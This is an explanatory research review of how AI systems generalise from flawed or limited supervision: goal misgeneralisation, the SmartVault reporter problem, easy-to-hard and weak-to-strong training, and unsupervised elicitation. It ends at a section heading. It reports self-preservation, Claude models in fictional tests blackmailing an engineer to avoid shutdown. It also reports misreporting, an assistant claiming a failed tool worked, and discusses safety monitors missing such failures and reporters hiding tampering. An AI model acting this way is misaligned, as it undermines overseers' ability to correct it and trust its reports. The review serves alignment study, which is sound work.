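An agent can also pick up a coin by accident, which makes the failure easy to underestimate. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained only with coins at the end still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. However, a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the first agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as before.

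Shah and colleagues also varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, so the training data did not have to cover every position. But a little variety was not enough in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around one corner, and the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

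Some training sets do not show which of several goals is intended. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not distinguished colour from shape, so the agent's inductive bias determined the choice.

Earlier training can settle such a tie in a language model. Anthropic trained models on written specifications that described different values, then fine-tuned them on the same data about preferences for cheese. Afterwards, each model expressed the values in its own specification on unrelated subjects, including art and transport.

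### How rare can the useful cases be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a game level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible at a rival goal while doing badly at the intended one. A CoinRun level is distinguishing if the coin is in the middle, but not if it is at the end.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the rival goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so

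average score lost by pursuing the rival goal ≤ α

Real training rarely finds the best possible agent. If training stops within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also suggests that more data of the same kind may not help, because doubling the number of levels leaves α unchanged. Doubling helps only if it brings training closer to the best score.

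In three maze games, the agents needed roughly the following shares of distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

A developer can manage with fewer distinguishing levels by showing them to the agent more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that select levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the methods select those levels more often.

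In theory, this solves the problem. The ideal agent has zero regret on every level, so an agent within ε of that standard loses at most ε on any level, however rare. In Cheese in the Corner, every tested version of the method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best achievable score exactly, worked in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. But exact calculation is possible only in simple games. When the method had to estimate the best score in Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

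These methods also assume that the score is correct on distinguishing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. The game meets this assumption because it awards the point for reaching the cheese wherever the cheese is. But a person looking at footage from a hacked camera would give the wrong answer full marks, so the method would measure no regret for that scene and have no basis for selecting it.

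### When more variety makes things worse

Many robots learn by copying recorded demonstrations, so they offer a test closer to labelled data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three robot-control models trained on a collection of over a million demonstrations from many separate datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead, a task from a different dataset in the collection. The models seemed to rely on how the scene looked and ignore the instruction.

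Xing and colleagues trace this to datasets that are each too uniform and have too little in common. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the position of an object, and v something that does not, such as the camera's viewpoint. They measure how closely the two are linked by

link = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the amount of variation in bits, and I is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. The link is 0 if u and v are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no positions or viewpoints in common,

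link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. If each dataset has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a demonstration came from, so I remains one bit despite that fall. More variety within each dataset only makes that bit a smaller part of the total. The viewpoint becomes less informative only if the datasets overlap.

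In a simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three models on two datasets, each with its own object positions and range of viewpoints. They then tested the models on positions from one dataset combined with viewpoints from the other. When the viewpoints within each dataset were too similar, or the two ranges were too far apart, the models relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together let all three succeed some of the time.

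More variety hurt performance when it introduced a new shortcut. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate in the new combinations fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm, using a large pretrained model called π0. In the model's fine-tuning data, each of two objects appeared from only one viewpoint. They then tried two ways of breaking this link between object and viewpoint. The shortcut score in the table is people's rating of how far the robot chose its task based on the viewpoint.

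| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own viewpoint | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0.00 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The demonstrations with the third object paired each viewpoint with a second task, so the model had to use the instruction to tell the two tasks apart. They did not show either of the original objects from a new viewpoint. The model mostly learned to follow instructions in general, even though it could have fitted the data by following them only for the third object and relying on the viewpoint for the other two. This is a small experiment, but it suggests that a few well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour in cases they do not cover.

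### Variety in training language models

Safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations, can learn a shortcut much like the one in CoinRun. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained classifiers on a deliberately restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that it left out. The classifiers often missed these failures. In the training data, whenever an assistant used a software tool, the tool worked and the label was "safe". In one test conversation, a tool failed and the assistant claimed it had worked, but the classifier still labelled the conversation safe. Adding detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data raised the share of failures caught only from 39% to 45%.

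Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined variety in the training of Anthropic's models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude models working without supervision sometimes behaved badly to achieve a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of these models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools.

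The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the assistant always refused to do anything unethical. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with about three times as much of this data.

A quite different dataset worked as well as that larger one, at one twenty-eighth the size. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Without a last step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

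Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations that contained harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, leaving the requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved on the tests slightly faster when trained on these conversations than on the originals.

A model that has seen only plain conversations could learn to behave well in general, or only when it has no tools. Adding unused tools may have distinguished between these two policies, even though it looks like surface variety. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in the tests when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, which is some evidence that good behaviour depended on familiar circumstances. Whether a feature of the data is superficial therefore depends on which competing policies a model is likely to learn.

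In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues separated the effect of varied conversations from the effect of what the training rewarded. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations about difficult situations in 12 fields, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did significantly worse on three.

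Covering many subjects does not seem to have been essential. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. What the model was rewarded for mattered much more. When it was trained on the original varied conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits had improved its results on seven.

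The researchers chose situations in which being helpful in the ordinary sense was not enough. In one, a user is about to stop taking a sedative without medical help and asks only for film recommendations. A model that only does what it is asked lists films, while a more careful one first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Training on this conversation favours the more careful model only if the warning earns a higher reward.

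These experiments show that well-chosen data can improve behaviour in situations very different from those in the training set. They are weaker evidence about honesty, because the tests score a model's answers and actions but don't establish what it has inferred about the world. A model that predicted what the graders would approve of might score equally well.

### Letting the deceiver write the label

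In the SmartVault, the equivalent of moving the coin is hacking the camera, and someone then has to supply the correct label. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to get that label.

The simplest way to add useful variety is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer checks for three others, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A policy that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the intended policy matches the operator's label.

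The operator can have a very large advantage, because setting up a trick is often much easier than detecting it, just as encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption.

However, the observer would understand the plan if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore use ordinary human concepts but apply them more thoroughly than a person does, checking for all hundred flaws. It would then detect every trick in the training data that the predictor had detected. If the predictor had missed a trick, the intended policy would give the wrong answer too. So the intended policy would do no better than this more thorough kind of imitation on any training example.

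The intended policy and a reporter limited to human concepts would differ once a stronger AI system ran the vault. That system might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The intended policy would report the tampering, but the limited reporter would not. Imitating the operator instead of the observer may not help either, because a person who carried out such a plan would probably have done so by accident and would be as fooled as everyone else.

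### Teaching people what the AI system has learned

The next idea is to use AI assistants to expand what people understand. The assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that human knowledge keeps pace with what the predictor learns. The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy, so researchers have proposed methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which roughly work by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work.

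An operator who had learned about transistors could design tampering that nobody would have understood before, and label it correctly. A reporter that used only the old human concepts would get those examples wrong, however good its reasoning was.

The difficulty is that science, which proceeds by steps people can follow, might need far more computation than gradient descent to acquire some kinds of knowledge. Gradient descent changes a model in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not the changes make sense to anyone. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less computation than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

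They wanted a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI system. Within that limit, people might still understand less than the predictor does. A reporter could then reason with the best understanding people had reached, match every label, and still miss tampering that depended on something people didn't yet understand.

This counterexample depends on a guess about how efficient science is compared with gradient descent. It would fail if someone showed that people with AI assistance can learn whatever gradient descent learns, and with similar efficiency. Christiano and colleagues did not see how to show this.

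### Giving people a better model of the world

If gradient descent is more efficient than science, people might use it to improve their beliefs about the world. A proposal called imitative generalisation would search through possible changes to those beliefs. For each change, a trained model predicts the forecasts that people with AI assistance would make if they adopted it. The search favours changes that lead to better forecasts and penalises changes that people consider improbable. People then use the improved beliefs to operate the vault and label the results.

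If the search worked as well as the predictor's own training, people would no longer be at a disadvantage. They could label tampering that the best scientific understanding within the budget would miss.

But the most accurate picture of the world might not include diamonds or robbers. Ideally, the search would add facts about transistors and keep everyday objects as they are. It might instead replace the whole picture with something unfamiliar, such as the mismatched low-level variables in the earlier examples. People could then predict the video accurately but be unable to tell where the diamond was. The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

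Christiano and colleagues thought the problem might still be solvable. In their thought experiment, aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program and a way to watch it run. Discovering the program's rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar objects might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it.

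They wanted to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model of the world, but could not. Without such a procedure, a search for a reporter might again find one that imitates people. They concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case, so they turned to penalties on complexity and computation time. Each method could still help in less extreme cases, because it adds examples that simpler kinds of imitation get wrong.

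### A quick labelling process and a careful one

Christiano's 2021 proposal uses two labelling processes and combines better labels with a favourable inductive bias. The ordinary process, used for most questions, is to ask a person. The careful process draws on camera footage, computer records and many people's answers, and may use AI systems to help interpret them. Developers can also use it to label imaginary scenes of situations too rare or dangerous to arrange. For example, a developer worried that labellers might be blackmailed can generate scenes of blackmail and label them very carefully.

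The labels go into two datasets. The small one contains only questions that the ordinary process answers correctly. The large one contains all of these, plus some that the ordinary process gets wrong and the careful process gets right. Christiano suggested that the large dataset might have a tenth more questions than the small one.

| Policy | Fits the small dataset | Fits the extra questions |
|---|---|---|
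| Imitates the ordinary process | Yes | No |
| Imitates the careful process | Yes | Yes |
| Intended policy | Yes | Yes |

To keep the model from imitating the careful process, Christiano relied on his earlier method of learning two policies together and requiring them to agree. This method can recover the bits the intended policy needs. The developer uses the small dataset to check that the two policies agree, and the large one to train the policy that will be used. Christiano hoped training would select the intended policy for use and pair it with a policy that imitates the ordinary process.

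For that pair to be the shortest one that fits, several things must be true:

- The careful process must be right about every question in the large dataset.
- The small dataset must be varied enough that a policy can hardly fit it without using language correctly.
- Imitating the careful process must take more bits than imitating the ordinary one.
- Agreement between the two labelling processes on the small dataset must be fairly unsurprising. Otherwise, the method would save bits for a pair that imitates both of them.

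Christiano expected the careful process to be harder to imitate mainly because it uses AI systems. A model cannot easily simulate other models as large as itself, so it would need a cleverer way to predict what they contribute. His biggest concern was that imitating the ordinary process efficiently might require equally complicated methods, in which case the careful process would be no harder to imitate.

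He also recognised that some policy outside his list might fit the data better. A possible example is the thorough reporter that Christiano and colleagues described later that year. It reasons with human concepts, but better than people do, and does not simulate the careful process or any AI assistants. It would fit the extra questions as long as human concepts can describe the mistakes those questions reveal.

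## Does training on questions people can answer carry over to harder ones?

A developer who can't get accurate labels for hard questions can train on easy ones, where the labels can be almost perfect, and hope that the model will answer the hard ones well too. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. But the intended and imitating policies agree on easy questions, so what the model does on harder ones depends on inductive bias, and researchers have to run experiments to find out.

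### What Christiano wanted to test

In the French experiment that Christiano proposed in 2021, a model trains on questions about grammar and vocabulary and is then tested on questions about tone. Since some categories are harder than others, he suggested comparing two models on the same category, one that had trained on it and one that hadn't. Researchers could also divide the questions by difficulty, for example training on sentences at school reading levels and testing on college-level ones. He wanted only three to five categories because he thought that in practice people will face a few large jumps, such as from questions a thorough analysis can settle to questions people never get right.

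Christiano guessed that labels for two categories would not be enough to get accurate answers in the third. He was more hopeful if people also penalised answers in the third category that were plainly of the wrong sort, which they can do without knowing the right answer. For example, a translation of the French word for "angry" is the wrong sort of answer to a question about whether a writer is angry or sad. A model that passes enough of these checks must give either true answers or very convincing false ones, and giving true answers may be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

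In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a reader put the chance of a negative result above 80% and doubted that checks for plausibility would help much, because a model can be coherent and still be arbitrarily wrong. Christiano answered that staying coherent under questioning requires a good understanding of what the words mean to people, which may rule out most inaccurate policies. He also said that a method meant to keep working as AI systems improve would have to produce answers that reflect "everything the system knows".

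He did not expect systems like GPT-3 to learn the imitating policy, so a failure in his experiment would probably have had a more ordinary cause. If the experiment had succeeded, imitation would have remained the main reason for pessimism. His biggest worry about using language models was that the test might be too easy. Pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French sentences and little convincing nonsense about them, but it contains no honest explanations for questions that no human can answer. A fairer test would use a program that had learned to play StarCraft and then had to explain the game without having read about it.

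### Early results on school and college questions

In early 2024, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported that easy labels worked nearly as well as hard ones. They measured a model's accuracy on hard questions after giving it easy labelled examples, hard labelled examples or none, and calculated

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

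The result is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they don't help at all. The main experiments used Llama-2 70B, an openly available model, with eight or ten worked examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
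| General knowledge | One or two facts to combine | Four or five facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| Mathematical word problems | Two or three steps | Six to eleven steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

Only the first estimate is precise. The hard test sets were small, and the gap can be small too. On the high-school and college questions together, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%, so a few more right or wrong answers would change the ratio a lot. Testing models of different sizes gave broadly similar results, as did fine-tuning the model on 160 examples instead of prompting it.

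Training carried over less well when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college questions, Hase and colleagues found that training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Even so, if hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same money on easy ones usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. If hard labels were also wrong twice as often, easy ones did better once their own error rate reached 10%.

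Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. They also had to use questions that people had labelled reliably, and they warn that the results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems. Their measure is less demanding than Christiano's, because a model can recover the whole gap by matching one trained on hard labels, and that model's answers may not reflect everything it has learned either.

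In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems graded in difficulty from level 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics, on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and tested it on 500 problems from all five levels. The 34-billion-parameter version solved 32.2% of the test problems, compared with 35.4% when the training solutions covered every level.

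They mainly proposed that a model's ability to judge solutions might carry over to harder problems better than its ability to produce them. They trained evaluators to mark the individual steps of solutions to easy problems, then had the model write many solutions to each test problem and took a vote among their answers, weighting each vote by the evaluator's score. This beat an unweighted vote, and by a wider margin on the harder problems. In programming, an evaluator trained only on introductory exercises picked the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model, which raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

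Sun and colleagues also used an evaluator to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with supervision only on easy problems, solved 34.0% of the test set, compared with the previous best of 33.0%, which used supervision on all levels. They did not calculate how much of the gap was recovered, because models trained on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on everything. However, most of the gain was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems.

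### Letting the model choose its own labels

If easy labels do almost as well as hard ones, the model may need little information from labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this by removing human labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a pretrained model label a set of questions itself and then trains the model on the result. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

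score = α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which tends to happen when a single idea explains them all. The second part penalises logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this penalty, the search might give every question the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

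Suppose four claims need to be labelled true or false: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test, and the reverse of each. Labelling the first two true and their reverses false is logically consistent, and a model with a concept of harmlessness can predict each label from the others. Labelling honesty and cheating as more harmless is also consistent, but those labels don't follow a single idea, so they are harder to predict.

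Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. If the score goes up, it keeps the change. If the score goes down by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), and it lowers T as it runs so that it accepts fewer of these changes over time. In one test, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately, because the search can revise earlier choices.

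Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels the search produced and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources.

| Task | Source of the other labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | Answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | Answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
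| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | One person per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |

In the third row, the model's own labels did better than human ones. But the test counted the majority view of four people as correct, so a model that always matched the majority would have scored 100%. The model had therefore become better at predicting what people in general would say.

The second row is also less impressive than it looks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the check for contradictions on that task used the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers. The check required all the wrong answers to a question to have the same label, so a model that recognised one as false could label the others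 correctly without recognising that they were false too. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. On the task of comparing responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished, even though the original researchers confirmed the settings.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues then tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, using a version that could handle more data. The pretrained model labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers fine-tuned it on these labels to make a reward model, which scores responses, and used the scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way from the human labels that Anthropic uses in production.

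The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, and it learned up to 2.5 times as fast. Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where answers are more clear-cut.

The judge was another reward model, the one Anthropic used in production for Claude 4 Opus. The comparison therefore shows how highly that model scored the responses, and a response that misled it would have counted as good. The comparison is good evidence that developers can make a useful assistant with few human labels, but weak evidence about honesty.

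### Three ways the benchmarks were too easy

Neither labelling without people nor training on easy questions gives the model direct information about the hard questions. Canavan and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the usual benchmarks hide this weakness because they have three convenient properties that real problems may lack: truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, about half of the examples are true, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tested the following methods on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which had only been pretrained.

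| Method | Human labels | How it judges a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | None | Puts the model's earlier answers in the prompt as examples, and repeats |
| Contrast-consistent search | None | Finds a pattern in the activations that gives "true" and "false" versions opposite, confident scores |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Uses the pattern along which the two versions differ most |
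| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy statements | Learns from simple statements about which number is larger |
| Combined probe | Easy statements | Learns from the easy labels and from contrast-consistent search together |
| Ensembles | None or easy statements | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes |

The first set of tests added *features more salient than truth*, meaning differences that stand out more to the model than whether a solution is correct. Each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor test is the most relevant to the choice between the two policies, because a method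 that follows the professor's answer reports what a person believes, much as the imitating policy does.

The same thing happened with differences that were already in the data. Naming the desired concept in the prompt was not enough to make the methods find it. One dataset contained political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked which comments in a collection of online comments were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods picked out toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

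*Unbalanced training sets* are likely wherever failures are rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a stand-in for malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, every method that depended on them had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use these training sets, so the imbalance could not affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

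Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search and PCA got worse when every training solution was correct, as the researchers expected, but did as well as before or better when every solution was wrong. The second result was surprising because both methods first subtract the average activation for "true" endings and the average for "false" endings, to remove the effect of the word itself. If every solution is wrong, every "true" ending makes a false statement, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth.

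For *questions with no definite answer*, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as views on the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

where the two kinds of statement have equal weight. It is 50% when the two sets of scores are distributed identically, and approaches 100% when the opinions cluster around the average mathematics score. Every method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal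 answers as correct. Some of the other label-free methods had merely learned to tell mathematics from politics.

### Do ensembles and combined methods help?

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by using labels for easy statements, which might exclude irrelevant patterns that a label-free method finds. They also hoped that a large ensemble of probes might include some that track truth, even if the most noticeable pattern does not. They weighted the probes either by how well they agreed with one another or by how well they did on the easy statements.

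Both ideas helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose answers on the political statements followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. The same ensembles failed on the online comments, where only bootstrapped prompting worked. No method did well on all three challenges, which is a problem for developers whose hard questions have no known answers. They can't tell which method has worked, and a method that passed every available benchmark could still fail on those questions without anyone noticing.

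These tests were a harder test of easy-to-hard generalisation than Hase's. The probe learned only from comparisons between numbers, which are very different from a politician's claims, although adding other simple subjects made little difference in preliminary tests. According to a reply in the comments on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, training on easy examples doesn't work well when the hard ones are different enough. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune the whole model, and they had the models judge statements without reasoning first. A developer who fine-tunes on many kinds of easy question might get better results.

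### Do labels only point at what the model already knows?

Hase and colleagues suspect that training on easy examples works by drawing out knowledge the model already has. On this view, labels mainly show which of the model's concepts the developer is asking about, so a few examples would be enough and their difficulty would hardly matter.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt was enough alone to recover 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correct examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model the subject and the form of the answers. Bootstrapping, together with a rule against contradictions, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Much of the success of internal coherence maximisation may therefore come from fairly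 simple techniques, and matching a few thousand correct labels on these benchmarks is not a demanding test.

Form is only part of the explanation. Hase and colleagues compared prompts containing real examples with prompts containing trivially easy questions in the same format, and the best real examples did significantly better in three of four comparisons. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own. The model learned less from the corrupted labels than from its own, perhaps because its own fitted its existing concepts.

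The pointing view fails most clearly when the model has no suitable concept to point at. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference. Internal coherence maximisation did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality, though a few labels could have conveyed the rule.

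Results from larger datasets are also evidence against it. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more percentage points. The label-free methods gained less, and mostly nothing, while some fell to near chance. The researchers conclude that a large set of correct labels probably teaches the model something new. They did not test internal coherence maximisation at this size.

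Wen and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested the reward models directly. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, human labels gave better results on average than the model's own. On two difficult test sets, one in mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on these human labels reached 66%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the label-free reward model had been slightly better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that an assistant built from that model also beat its human-supervised counterpart. They still expect label-free training to do better once models greatly exceed human ability at the task.

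Even if labels mainly select something the model has already learned, they may select its prediction of what a careful person would say instead of its estimate of what is true. Most of these benchmarks can't distinguish the two, because careful people wrote the answer keys.

One of Wen and colleagues' experiments comes closer. The task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, and the correct answers came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time. A model using its own labels was right about 80% of the time, the same as one using the bloggers' reports. It was therefore not predicting what the annotators would say, but it had never seen their labels. When the researchers put those labels in the prompt instead, the model performed below its full ability.

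## What happens when the supervisor knows less than the model?

Training on easy questions depends on finding some that are similar enough to the hard ones. If there are none, the developer has to train on the hard questions, with labels that are often wrong. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the hope that a capable model trained on a less capable supervisor's flawed labels will surpass the supervisor. The model would have to learn from the labels what the task is, and then do it better than the supervisor.

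### A small model labels data for a large one

Nobody can mark answers to questions that are beyond human ability, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy in which a small language model takes the place of the human supervisor. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best score the student could have reached. They called this score the ceiling, and defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

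PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its ceiling. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which identified 56.6% of test images correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels scored 60.7%, and the same student trained on correct labels scored 63.7%, its ceiling. The PGR was therefore 4.1/7.1, or 58%. A stronger student trained on AlexNet's labels was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its PGR was only 42% because its ceiling was 74.9%.

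The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even for very large gaps in size, and often over 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's own confident answers |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | A chain of models, each training a slightly larger one |
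| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the responses |

The third task, which most closely resembles how developers train assistants, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

The method in the first row replaces each label with a mixture:

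target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor labels a statement true (1), while the student leans towards false (0). For the largest students, the weight α on the student's own answer reached 0.75, so the target is 0.25 and training pushes the student towards "false". α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the labels. The method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped little or did harm when the two models were similar in size, and it would also reinforce a student's confident mistakes.

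Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before training had covered the whole dataset once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

Even so, training the student on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to recover from its activations. Linear probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on the original model's activations, 78% after fine-tuning the model on weak labels, and 82% after fine-tuning it on only correct labels.

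### Which mistakes does the student copy?

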